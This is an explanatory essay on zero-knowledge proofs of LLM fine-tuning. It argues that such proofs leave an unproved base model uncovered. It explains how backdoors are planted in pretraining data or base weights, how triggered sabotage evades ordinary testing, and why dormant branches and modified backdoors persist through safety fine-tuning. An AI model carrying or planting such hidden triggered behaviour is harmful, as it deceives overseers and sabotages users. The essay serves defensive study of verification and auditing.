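# Hidden behaviours in an unproved base model that survive a proved safety fine-tuning stage

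## What a proof of fine-tuning covers and what it leaves out

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a particular set of neural-network weights came from a declared training procedure run on declared data. It lets a company convince an outsider that it trained a model the way it said it did, without handing over the model or the data. Large language models go through several stages of training, though, and a company may prove only some of them. Here, the company proves the late stage that trains the model to refuse harmful requests and behave well, but not the much longer stage before it, which produced the starting weights.

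Those starting weights may carry a hidden behaviour, one that ordinary testing misses but some condition triggers. If the behaviour survives fine-tuning, the model is still unsafe even though the proof is valid. The proof's value then depends on whether safety training tends to remove such behaviour, whether an auditor could find it in the weights, and what anyone could feasibly prove about the earlier training.

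Suppose a company wants to sell an AI assistant and a regulator wants evidence that the assistant went through safety training. The company publishes a short string that commits it to the assistant's starting weights. It then carries out the safety training and publishes a proof that covers only that training.

### The training pipeline

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions, let alone decline some of them. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on example conversations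 with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a procedure scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Safety fine-tuning is further training by either method that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well.

The stages have more in common than their names suggest. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with a single loss function, the quantity that training pushes down:

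L(W; x, m) = −Σᵢ mᵢ₊₁ · log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ; W)

Here W stands for the weights, x for a sequence of tokens, and m for a string of ones and zeros marking the tokens that count. In pretraining every token after the first counts. In supervised fine-tuning m is zero on the user's prompt and one on the response, so that only the answer contributes. Methods that train on preferences or rewards put a different score in place of L. In each stage an optimizer then takes many small steps of the form

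Wₜ₊₁ = Opt(Wₜ, ∇L(Wₜ; xₜ, mₜ), ηₜ, sₜ)

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η sets the size of the step and s is the optimizer's running memory of earlier steps. Fine-tuning takes whatever weights pretraining left behind and goes on stepping from there.

Pretraining takes far more computation than the stages that follow it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a whole training pipeline at small scale to study planted behaviour, and their figures give a rough idea of the proportions. They pretrained their largest model, with 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, which took four and a half days on 16 GPUs. Supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples took under eight hours on 8 GPUs. Training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers took 25 minutes on 8 GPUs, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line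 tasks took nine hours on 4 GPUs. In total, pretraining used roughly 1,730 GPU-hours and the later stages used about 100. If a company with this pipeline proved every step after pretraining, it would have proved about a twentieth of the computation that made the model.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The regulator could check the company's account by repeating the training, if the company handed over the weights, the data and the settings. Companies mostly refuse because the weights and data are their main commercial assets. Two cryptographic tools let the regulator check the training without the company disclosing them.

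A commitment lets the company fix its choice of weights without revealing them. To commit to a message M, which can be as long as a full set of weights, the company picks a random number ρ and publishes the short string c = Com(M; ρ). The scheme has to be *binding*, so that the company cannot later open c to reveal a different message, and *hiding*, so that nobody can learn anything about M from c.

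A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover (the company) convince a verifier (the regulator) that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Cryptographers ask three things of it, and Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, give the standard definitions in terms of a security parameter λ, which the designer can turn up for more safety:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts, except perhaps with a probability that vanishes rapidly as λ grows.
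- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, no prover with realistic computing power can get the verifier to accept, except again with a vanishing probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns only that the statement is true.

A proof is zero-knowledge if a program called a simulator, which sees only the public statement and none of the secrets, can produce fake transcripts of the whole exchange that no efficient test can tell from real ones. A real transcript then cannot have leaked a secret, because the regulator could have generated something just as informative alone.

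Soundness can be very strong. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses one check in which a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³. Forgery is therefore a minor concern with the company's proof. If the mathematics is right and the software has no bugs, the regulator can be almost certain that the proved statement is true, and should ask what that statement is.

### The statement that the company proves

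Cryptographers write such a statement as a relation between public strings and private values. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, do this for a much simpler kind of model, built from decision trees: the prover knows a model and a dataset that match two public commitments, and the model is what the training algorithm returns on that dataset. Fine-tuning needs one more ingredient, since it starts from existing weights. Write W₀ for the base model, D for the fine-tuning data, r for the random choices made along the way (the order of the examples, for instance), W* for the finished model, and FT for the declared procedure, which is the optimizer step above repeated a set number of times. The company publishes four commitments and proves that it knows private values for which all of the following hold:

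- c₀ = Com(W₀; ρ₀)
- c_D = Com(D; ρ₁)
- c_r = Com(r; ρ₂)
- c* = Com(W*; ρ₃)
- W* = FT(W₀, D; r)

Some commitment schemes hide the message so completely that any string c is a commitment to every possible message under some choice of ρ. With such a scheme, it would be trivially true that suitable weights exist, so the proof has to show that the prover knows them. Proofs of training therefore aim for knowledge soundness, which means that a prover whose proof is accepted must hold weights and data that satisfy the relation.

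The last line also assumes that W₀, D and r fully determine the output of FT. Ordinary training does not quite meet this assumption. Melissaris and colleagues point out that floating-point arithmetic can give different results on different hardware, which leaves a verifier no unique run to check against, so they rewrote their training algorithm in fixed-point arithmetic. The randomness can also be exploited. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning a case in which an adversary degrades a model on chosen classes just by manipulating the random choices in training. A commitment to r stops the company from changing r later, but somebody still has to make sure that the company did not choose r to suit itself.

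With all that in place, the regulator knows that the company ran the whole safety stage using only the declared examples, and that this produced W*.

W₀ appears in two lines of the statement, and neither restricts what it can be. The first, c₀ = Com(W₀; ρ₀), can hold for any weights, because a company can commit to any weights it chooses. The last line can too, since FT runs from whatever starting point the company gives it and W* is the result. So for every possible base model, clean or sabotaged, there is a true statement of this form, and completeness guarantees that a company that ran the declared procedure can prove it. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it protects the regulator only against false statements.

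Suppose a model is a table with three rows: a harmful request, an ordinary request, and an ordinary request containing a certain odd phrase. In the base model, the first row holds a harmful answer, the second a helpful one, and the third an act of sabotage. Fine-tuning overwrites exactly the rows that appear in the dataset D, and D contains only the harmful request, paired with a refusal. The company runs this fine-tuning and proves that it did, and the regulator accepts the proof, but the third row still holds the sabotage. In a real network, training on one input changes the responses to many others, so the sabotage might well disappear as a side effect. Whether it does depends on how networks learn, and the regulator cannot determine this from the proof.

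Designers of fine-tuning proofs acknowledge these limits. Shang and colleagues assume that a trusted provider releases the base model, and write that their guarantee does not extend to "correctness or benign behavior of the resulting model". *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) starts from public weights. Publication lets anyone examine the base weights W₀, but it does not establish how they were produced.

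The relation also fixes D without requiring that D be any good, so a company could commit to useless or malicious examples and prove, correctly, that it trained on them. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes certificates for a different property of models, explicitly excludes from its threat model a provider who freely chooses or forges the committed dataset. Another gap is that the relation does not tie W* to the model that answers customers' queries, which would take a separate proof for each answer. These gaps look easier to close than the one at W₀. The regulator could ask to read D, which is small compared with pretraining data, and proofs of single model outputs already exist.

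Proving pretraining too is difficult because of the computation it would take. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training is long-running, stateful and often randomized. Pretraining is by far the longest part of training. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) judge that zero-knowledge methods that check every training update are usually too slow to be practical.

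### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Most of the evidence on hidden behaviour concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose and that is set off by a trigger, which is some pattern or circumstance in the input. NIST traces the idea to a 2017 attack on image classifiers, in which a small patch on a picture made the classifier assign the attacker's chosen label. In a language model, the planted behaviour can be much more complex than a wrong label, and in a model that operates a computer, it can be an action. Planting a behaviour by inserting documents into the training data is called poisoning.

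The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Researchers report it alongside performance on clean inputs, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) does, because a backdoor that damaged the model's ordinary work would soon be noticed. Hu and colleagues found no such damage. At the largest size, their poisoned base models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command on one set of ordinary command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on trigger-free versions of the attack prompts, so a regulator who ran only ordinary tests would have seen nothing odd. Models without poison never produced the command, with or without the trigger.

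An attack success rate means little until one knows how many tries it allows. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the planted behaviour on one try and not on the next. Pass@k is the share of prompts on which at least one of k tries succeeds, and Pass@1 is the ordinary single-try rate. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, then

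Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Hu and colleagues measured a single-try rate of p = 1.8% at the end of their pipeline for a trigger made of a rare string. At that rate, the formula gives 1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44 for 32 tries, so the behaviour would appear at least once on about 44% of prompts.

The measured Pass@32 was 10.5%, well above the single-try rate of 1.8% but far below the 44% given by the formula, which assumes that the model is equally likely to misbehave on every prompt. In the experiment, all the misbehaviour came from about a tenth of the prompts. On those, the model must have misbehaved in roughly one try out of six (1.8 divided by 10.5), while on the rest it did nothing wrong in 32 attempts. For a trigger made of text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the single-try rate was 50.9% and Pass@32 was 92.7%.

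Hu and colleagues use Pass@32 as their headline figure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That seems right when a single act hands over control of a user's machine. If the harm builds up over many answers, the single-try rate is more natural. A higher Pass@32 in one experiment than the single-try rate in another does not show that the first backdoor is stronger.

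### Where a hidden behaviour can come from

Everything so far holds regardless of who put the behaviour into W₀. The four main possibilities differ in what the culprit controls and whether the company knows.

An outsider can poison a model's pretraining data by planting text on the web. Developers scrape text from so many sources that, as NIST notes, attackers have many places to plant material, and poisoned text in a corpus of that size may be very hard to find. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attacker could only add documents, amounting to at most 0.1% of the pretraining data, and had no access to the model's architecture or to the later training, which was clean. The developer in such a case is a victim that ran every stage honestly. It would pass any test of its honesty, and its proof of fine-tuning would be true even though the base model was trained on poisoned data.

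The company may also not have done the pretraining itself, since many developers start from a base model that somebody else made. NIST lists maliciously designed pretrained models as a separate attack. A malicious supplier controls all of the pretraining and can also alter the weights directly afterwards, which requires no poisoned documents that anyone could find. The supplier does not need to know the customer. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), the attacker releases a backdoored model without knowing who will deploy it or for what. When the researchers tested their backdoored models on a ticket-processing task that the attacker had not known about, one of the triggers still worked at least 97% of the time on all four models.

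Proofs of training exist because verifiers do not want to trust the trainer. Liang and colleagues assume a trainer who need not follow the training procedure or the protocol, and Melissaris and colleagues worry about a dishonest provider who ships a hand-crafted model, mixes in unauthorized data or skips parts of the training. A proof of fine-tuning rules out skipped steps and undeclared data within that one stage, but it does not rule out a hand-crafted W₀, so the regulator must still trust the company about the base model. A dishonest company also has an advantage over any outsider trying to plant a hidden behaviour, because it knows which fine-tuning it will declare. It can run that fine-tuning in private, check whether the behaviour survives, and commit to W₀ only if it does.

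Finally, a hidden behaviour may arise by accident. Pretraining fits the weights to whatever regularities the text contains, and nobody has examined each one. Some may cause bad conduct under conditions that no tester thought of. Such behaviour isn't a backdoor, because nobody planted it, but its effect on a user could be the same. An auditor might not be able to tell the two apart. NIST cites work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

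## The case for proving only the fine-tuning stage

Even though W₀ remains unproved, a regulator may have good reason to ask for a proof of only the fine-tuning stage. Many developers build on the same public base models. Anyone can examine those weights, and what one person finds is useful to everyone else who starts from them. Fine-tuning is usually private and differs between products, so outsiders can't check each other's work. A proof therefore adds most at the fine-tuning stage, which is also the stage a company might be able to afford to prove.

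### Tampering after pretraining

Most work on proving fine-tuning concerns a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix W of the base model and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. The trained matrices fit in a small file, called an adapter, that people can share and add to their own copy of the base model.

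According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often deploy them after at most a quick sanity check. The same paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor into an adapter. Shang and colleagues add that whoever controls the fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. In all these cases the base model may be sound.

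A proof requirement would make the uploader commit to a dataset and prove that the adapter was trained on it. An uploader who had poisoned the data would have to include the poisoned examples, and a reader might notice them. Reading ten thousand examples is tedious, and a careful attacker will make the bad ones look unremarkable, but it is a better-defined task than looking for a backdoor in the weights.

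Proofs also help to assign responsibility. Suppose three companies fine-tune the same public base and one of the assistants turns out to sabotage its users' work. If the company that made it has a valid proof, investigators can rule out hidden training steps and undeclared data within the proved stage. That leaves the declared data, the declared procedure and the base as possible causes. Akgül and colleagues add a manifest that ties the proof to the data's sources and licences and to quotas on how much of each source the trainer may use.

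### Proving the computation

Liao, Wang and colleagues built VeriLoRA, a system that proves LoRA fine-tuning step by step. They released it as zkLoRA in August 2025 and presented it under its new name at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026.

The prover begins by committing to the base weights and to the starting values of A and B. For every training step it then proves the forward pass, in which the model predicts the tokens of an example and incurs a loss, and the backward pass, which works out how the loss would respond to small changes in A and B. Finally it proves the update itself:

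Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ − η ∂L/∂Aₜ

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − η ∂L/∂Bₜ

There is no update for W, because LoRA never changes it.

Most of the work in these passes is matrix multiplication. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the prover can state its claim as the value of one very long sum. In a procedure called sumcheck, the verifier sends one random challenge per round, and each round halves the number of terms. A sum of 2ⁿ terms therefore takes n rounds, after which the verifier checks only a few values against the commitments. Other operations, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, don't reduce to sums and products so easily. For these, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table of correct pairs. Liao and colleagues use tables with 65,536 entries and split larger numbers across several tables.

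The system may not cover everything in a safety stage. It covers only plain gradient descent on the next-token loss over supplied examples. If a company also used reinforcement learning, it would need further proofs that the model generated the answers and that the declared procedure scored them.

VeriLoRA also keeps the base weights secret, along with the adapter and the data. This secrecy is a problem when the base is public, because the regulator wants to know that c₀ commits to the public weights. The company can solve this by revealing ρ₀, the random number used in the commitment, so that anyone can recompute c₀ from the public weights and compare. Without this or a similar check, the argument from public inspection fails, because the company could have started from a different base.

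### What the proof costs

Liao and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 13 billion weights on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. Proving one training step on one example took from 122 seconds for a 3-billion-weight LLaMA model to 249 seconds for a 13-billion-weight OPT model. Verification took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds, and committing to the weights took 156 to 554 seconds.

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reran the published VeriLoRA code; Wang also co-wrote the VeriLoRA paper. They consider LoRA the natural place to start because the base model stays fixed, so the prover can commit to it once and reuse the commitment at every step. For a 7-billion-weight model, opening that commitment took about 11.5 seconds per step whether the example had 64 tokens or 2,048. The rest of the proving time grew with length, and the total ranged from 38 to 327 seconds across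 two model sizes. Verification was slower than the VeriLoRA paper had suggested, taking 14–31% of proving time and more than five seconds even in the fastest case.

It is less clear how much slower this is than ordinary training. Liao and colleagues estimate a factor of roughly 1,000, and Xia and colleagues repeat that estimate, but the original timings for the 3-billion-weight model, 122 seconds against 0.89 for ordinary training, give a factor of 137.

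The total computing time matters more to the regulator, and it seems manageable. It has to be estimated because the published figures are for single steps. Suppose the safety stage uses 10,000 examples, each seen once. At the speeds Liao and colleagues report, proving it would take about 340 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 690 for the slowest. The company already has the intermediate weights from the real run, so it could prove different steps on different machines and finish in one to two days with 16 GPUs. Checking all the proofs would take the regulator five to ten hours.

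Proving the fine-tuning stage takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large. The 144,000 examples in the pipeline that Hu and colleagues built would take about 4,900 GPU-hours to prove at the smallest model's proving speed. That is more than twice what their whole pipeline used, including pretraining, if we ignore differences in hardware. But pretraining took at least 27 times as much computation as that round of fine-tuning. It also changes every weight at every step, so a prover would have no fixed base whose commitment it could reuse. Liang and colleagues call proving the full training process prohibitively expensive for models of this type. The computational case for proving only fine-tuning is therefore strong relative to proving pretraining, and fairly strong in absolute terms if the safety dataset is small.

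Akgül and colleagues report better times, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on examples of 2,048 tokens. They also fold the step proofs into a single 4–6 MB certificate that a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds, so the regulator would no longer need hours to check the proofs. But in their survey of such systems, Xia and colleagues list the size of the model behind these timings as not reported, so they are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

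If the regulator is allowed to see the weights and data, it can settle for a check that takes less computation. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the trainer seals a record of every step. The auditor picks steps at random, favouring those with unusual records, and reruns them. In a test on a 7-billion-weight model, the researchers tampered with three of 100 steps. The audit took 145 seconds, against 363 for the training, and caught a false report after replaying 34 steps. However, such an audit can easily miss a small deviation. An auditor that checks 10 of 200 steps, chosen uniformly at random, has a 5% chance of picking the tampered step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of picking at least one if there are ten.

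ReplayAudit shares two limits with the cryptographic proofs. It does not cover harmful data that the trainer openly committed to. And when the researchers left the base model's identifier out of the sealed records, a trainer could swap the base model without detection.

### Proving a limit on change

A regulator may care less about the exact training run than about how far the finished model has moved from a base it already accepts. Shang and colleagues designed *Fine-Tuning Integrity* for this purpose. Their setting has three parties. A trusted provider releases the base W₀ with a commitment to it. An untrusted fine-tuner produces W*, and may have poisoned the data or edited the weights by hand. A verifier decides what kind of change to allow. The fine-tuner then proves that it knows weights that match the two commitments and satisfy

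W* − W₀ ∈ F

where F is the set of allowed changes. The verifier can define F separately for each weight matrix. It might allow only changes of rank r or less, or changes to at most k entries, or changes whose overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is at most ε.

The relation no longer includes the dataset D or the procedure FT. The proof doesn't show how the fine-tuner arrived at W*, but the computation needed to generate it no longer depends on the number of training steps.

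The low-rank check turns matrices into polynomials. The change Δ = W* − W₀ becomes a polynomial P(X, Y) in which the coefficient of XⁱYʲ is the entry of Δ in row i and column j. A matrix has rank at most r if it is a sum of r terms, each a column multiplied by a row, as BA is. So if Δ has rank at most r, P equals f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + fᵣ(X)gᵣ(Y) for some polynomials f and g. The fine-tuner commits to these and to the polynomials for W₀ and W*. The verifier then picks random numbers x and y, each from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, and checks that the two sides are equal at (x, y). If the rank of Δ is higher than r, the two sides are different polynomials whatever f and g the fine-tuner chose, and different polynomials of low degree agree at only a tiny fraction of points. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the degree is at most 8,190, so a false claim passes with probability at most 8,190/2²⁵⁶,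 which gives the earlier bound of 2⁻²⁴³.

In tests, the check rejected all 500 attempts to pass off a rank-16 change as rank 8. Shang and colleagues also certified a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The proof took 6.2 minutes to generate on one processor core and was 1.7 MB in size, and the verifier needed 10.5 milliseconds to check it. Their prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so these figures are better evidence of how time and proof size grow than of what a finished product would achieve.

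The check on overall size has a more serious problem. It takes random projections of Δ and accepts if all of them are small. Proving that cheating fails this check requires a lower bound on how often a large change produces a large projection, but the paper's proof uses an upper bound. The GPT-2 certificate relies on this check for its feedforward matrices, so the low-rank part is safer to build on.

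A proof of LoRA training automatically establishes the rank limit, since BA cannot have a rank above r. Some evidence suggests that this limit restricts what a malicious fine-tuner can do. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found that LoRA resisted backdoors in the fine-tuning data up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on some datasets, and about equally well on another. The protection is only partial, since other researchers have reliably backdoored adapters.

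### Behaviour that was already in the base

Fine-Tuning Integrity depends entirely on the provider being trustworthy, and Shang and colleagues do not claim that a model that passes is safe. If W₀ contains a backdoor, the fine-tuner can prove a small change just as easily, because the relation restricts only the difference between the two models. A fine-tuner could even return W₀ unchanged. The change would then have rank zero, size zero and no altered entries, so it would satisfy every policy described above, and the backdoor would remain.

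A tight limit on the weight change also makes the backdoor harder to remove. Shang and colleagues point out that if a network's outputs vary smoothly enough with its weights, a weight change of size at most ε can move the outputs by at most Lε, where L is a constant that depends on the network. They give this as a reason to think small changes have small effects, but the same bound holds on triggered inputs. Suppose that on some triggered input the base model scores the malicious token at least g above every other token. Fine-tuning can move each score by at most Lε, so it can shrink this lead by at most 2Lε. If g is larger than 2Lε, the malicious token still scores highest, so no safety training within the limit can remove the backdoor on that input.

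Shang and colleagues warn that the bound can be conservative, so in practice it may settle few cases for good or bad answers. But a bound tight enough to guarantee that fine-tuning did not overturn a good answer with a lead of g also guarantees that it did not overturn a bad one with the same lead.

With a limit on rank the picture is less clear. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, analysed a simple classifier, a single poisoned matrix to which LoRA adds an update Δ multiplied by a scaling factor s. Under their assumptions, the classifier prefers the correct label on a triggered input whenever

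s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which the poisoned matrix and the update can stretch an input. The number ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes the classifier towards the attacker's label, and ρ_eff measures how well the update counteracts that push. ρ_eff must be positive.

Suppose, with made-up values, that ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25 and the poisoned matrix is 20 times as strong as the update. Then s has to exceed 40, whereas it was 2 in the ReplayAudit experiments.

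The condition does not depend on rank. Luong and Chen conclude that LoRA forgets backdoors poorly mainly because its updates are weak and badly aimed, rather than because of their low rank. In the two families of language model they measured, the updates were far weaker than the pretrained weights in every layer. A rank limit alone would therefore still allow a strong corrective update, but ordinary LoRA training doesn't seem to produce one. In one experiment in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024), a backdoor in a LLaMA model kept an attack success rate near 100% after LoRA training on clean data, compared with 14% after full fine-tuning.

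LoRA makes the proof practical because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged, but this also makes it poorly suited to removing hidden behaviours from the base. That is a problem for anyone who wants the proof to provide assurance about the finished model. A company could choose full fine-tuning in the hope of erasing more of these behaviours, but it would lose the reusable commitment to the base weights and the limit on the update's rank.

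### What the view can claim

The case for proving only the fine-tuning stage is strongest when the base model is public and its provider and the fine-tuner are different organisations, as when a software firm adapts a well-known open model for hospitals. The regulator can then trust the provider for reasons unrelated to the proof, and use the proof to control the firm. The case is weak when one company does both jobs, because the regulator has to trust the company as provider while distrusting it as fine-tuner. If the base is also private, nobody outside the company has inspected it.

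If the regulator has other grounds for trusting the base model and knows that c₀ commits to it, a valid proof of the fine-tuning computation shows that this stage introduced no harm beyond what its declared data and procedure allow. A proof that bounds only the size of the change supports a weaker claim, because a harmful edit may fit within the bound.

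## The case that the proof must reach the base model

If the regulator has no other reason to trust the base model, a proof of fine-tuning supports the conclusion that the finished model is safe only if fine-tuning makes every base model safe, including a sabotaged one. The case for extending the proof to the base model rests on the claim that ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee this.

### A contract between stages

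Programmers often reason about a large program by giving each part a contract: if the input meets one condition, the output will meet another. The same device fits a training pipeline. Let S be a set of base models and let P be the property of having no hidden behaviour. The contract for fine-tuning is

if W₀ ∈ S, then FT(W₀, D; r) has P

To conclude that the finished model W* has P, the regulator must know that W* is FT(W₀, D; r), that W₀ belongs to S, and that the contract holds. The company's proof establishes only the first of these.

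The regulator still needs evidence that W₀ belongs to S and that the contract holds. It can choose S, but making one of these easier to establish makes the other harder. If S contains every possible set of weights, then W₀ ∈ S is trivially true, but the contract must guarantee P for every possible base model. A single surviving backdoor would refute that guarantee, and in the pipeline that Hu and colleagues built, one planted behaviour still appeared in about half of single tries after all the later training.

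That result refutes the contract only for the procedure and data that Hu and colleagues used. Another company's fine-tuning might have removed the same backdoor. But this gives the regulator little reassurance, because a dishonest company can test its backdoor against its own fine-tuning beforehand.

If S contains only base models without hidden behaviour, the contract becomes much more believable, because fine-tuning only has to avoid adding anything bad, and the regulator can read D. But the regulator then needs evidence that W₀ is clean, which is about as hard to get as evidence that W* is clean. As a compromise, S could be the set of models that honest pretraining on clean data could produce. A proof of pretraining would help to show that W₀ is in S.

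A single hidden behaviour that survives fine-tuning shows that removal isn't guaranteed, but not how often such behaviour survives. If the behaviour arises by accident, the survival rate matters, and a regulator might reasonably accept a low one. But a malicious supplier chooses the base weights W₀ and can pick weights whose hidden behaviour survives, so a low average survival rate is weak evidence that the supplier's model is safe.

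### Weights that fine-tuning never changes

It helps to start with a case in which survival is certain. Suppose the base model computes

f(x) = a(x; θ) + b(x; φ)

The part a, with weights θ, does the ordinary work. The branch b, with its own weights φ, outputs exactly zero unless the input contains a trigger, in which case its output is large enough to override a. Suppose also that no fine-tuning example contains the trigger or anything close to it. Then b outputs zero on every example, and would still do so if φ changed slightly. The loss on the fine-tuning data therefore doesn't depend on φ at all:

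∂L/∂φ = 0

A gradient step changes θ and leaves φ unchanged. This is also true of an optimizer that keeps a running average of past gradients, provided the average starts at zero, because every gradient for φ is zero. Fine-tuning lowers the loss and the model starts refusing harmful requests, but the branch does not change at all. This network is a version of the three-row table from the first section.

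Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step whether or not it has a gradient. With learning rate η and decay rate λ, each step multiplies φ by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps the remaining fraction is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ

For η = 2 × 10⁻⁵, λ = 0.01 and T = 3,000, this is 0.9994. Even if the shrinkage compounded across ten layers, the branch would keep 99.4% of its output. Halving the weights would take about 3.5 million steps.

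These settings are not far from real ones. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored coding models 3,000 steps of harmless supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the decay rate were 0.01, as it was when they planted the backdoor, the remaining fraction would be 0.9985. Their reinforcement learning stage used no weight decay.

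Some real networks come close to having such a branch. In mixture-of-experts language models, a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *BadMoE* (2025) plants backdoors in experts that ordinary inputs seldom activate, where they interfere less with the model's normal work. Because these experts are seldom used rather than never used, their weights can still receive a gradient when an ordinary token passes through them during fine-tuning.

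Reinforcement learning also leaves much of a network unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it does not update all the weights, even when all of them are trainable. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more than 70% of weights keep their initial values, whereas supervised fine-tuning changes weights densely. But a backdoor could depend on some of the weights that do change. The same paper found that the updates within each layer are nearly full-rank, so they can alter the layer's output in almost any direction.

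The idealised example also makes the convenient assumption that b receives the input directly. In a deep network, a branch in a late layer receives the output of earlier layers, which fine-tuning changes. The trigger could then reach the branch in a different form and fail to activate the backdoor, even though the zero gradient leaves the branch's own weights, φ, unchanged.

### When the backdoor shares weights with everything else

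In most networks the planted behaviour and the ordinary work use many of the same weights, so fine-tuning on harmless examples affects both. To see how, define the backdoor loss L_bd as the negative log-probability that the model gives to the malicious output on a triggered input, averaged over such inputs. A low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. Write G_bd for the gradient of this loss and G_ft for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, both taken with respect to all the weights W. One plain gradient step moves the weights to W − ηG_ft, and to first order

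L_bd(W − ηG_ft) ≈ L_bd(W) − η G_bd · G_ft

The change in backdoor loss depends on the inner product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, G_bd is (1, 2) and η is 0.01. If G_ft is (2, −2), the inner product is −2, so the backdoor loss rises by 0.02 and the backdoor gets weaker. If G_ft is (2, −1), the inner product is zero and the backdoor loss doesn't change. If G_ft is (2, 1), the inner product is 4 and the backdoor gets stronger, even though nobody has shown the model a trigger.

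So fine-tuning can remove a backdoor the developer knows nothing about, but it isn't guaranteed to. For the inactive branch, the inner product of the fine-tuning gradient and the backdoor gradient is close to zero, because the fine-tuning gradient lies entirely in θ and nearly all of the backdoor gradient lies in φ.

Zhan and colleagues measured this interaction in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They computed the component of the gradient on harmless examples that lies along the backdoor gradient. For ordinary backdoors, this component was between −0.079 and −0.135 in all three models, so harmless training initially pushed against the backdoor. After the researchers modified the models to make the backdoors more persistent, the component was slightly positive in all three. The modification also made the backdoors stronger to begin with. In the 7-billion-weight model, the attack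 success rate after supervised fine-tuning was 20% for the ordinary backdoor and 74% for the modified one.

Fine-tuning that raises the backdoor loss may still raise it too little to remove the behaviour. If the loss on an input is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the model gives the whole malicious output more than half the probability. Each token in that output is then the most likely next token, so a model that always picks the most likely token will produce the output in full. The backdoor strength that Zhan and colleagues report implies an initial average loss of roughly 0.00002 for the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model. That loss would have to grow more than ten-thousandfold before the behaviour could start to fail on a typical input.

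Whether it grows that much depends on the whole course of training, because both gradients change at every step. Zhan and colleagues say that the first-order formula does not predict the full trajectory, and one of their results illustrates why. They made a variant of the backdoor that also fired on 99% of ordinary inputs. Its attack success rate fell to zero within the first pass through the fine-tuning data, even though its gradient component (−0.058) was less negative than that of the backdoor that partly survived (−0.079). The obvious explanation is that the fine-tuning examples directly contradicted a behaviour that fired on nearly everything, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

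*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) derives an upper bound on the backdoor loss after clean fine-tuning, assuming that fine-tuning does not make the model worse at its ordinary task. Developers try to satisfy that assumption, so good fine-tuning is no defence by itself. The bound gets lower as the gradients of the backdoor and clean tasks become better aligned, but an attacker who hasn't seen the later fine-tuning data can only estimate that alignment.

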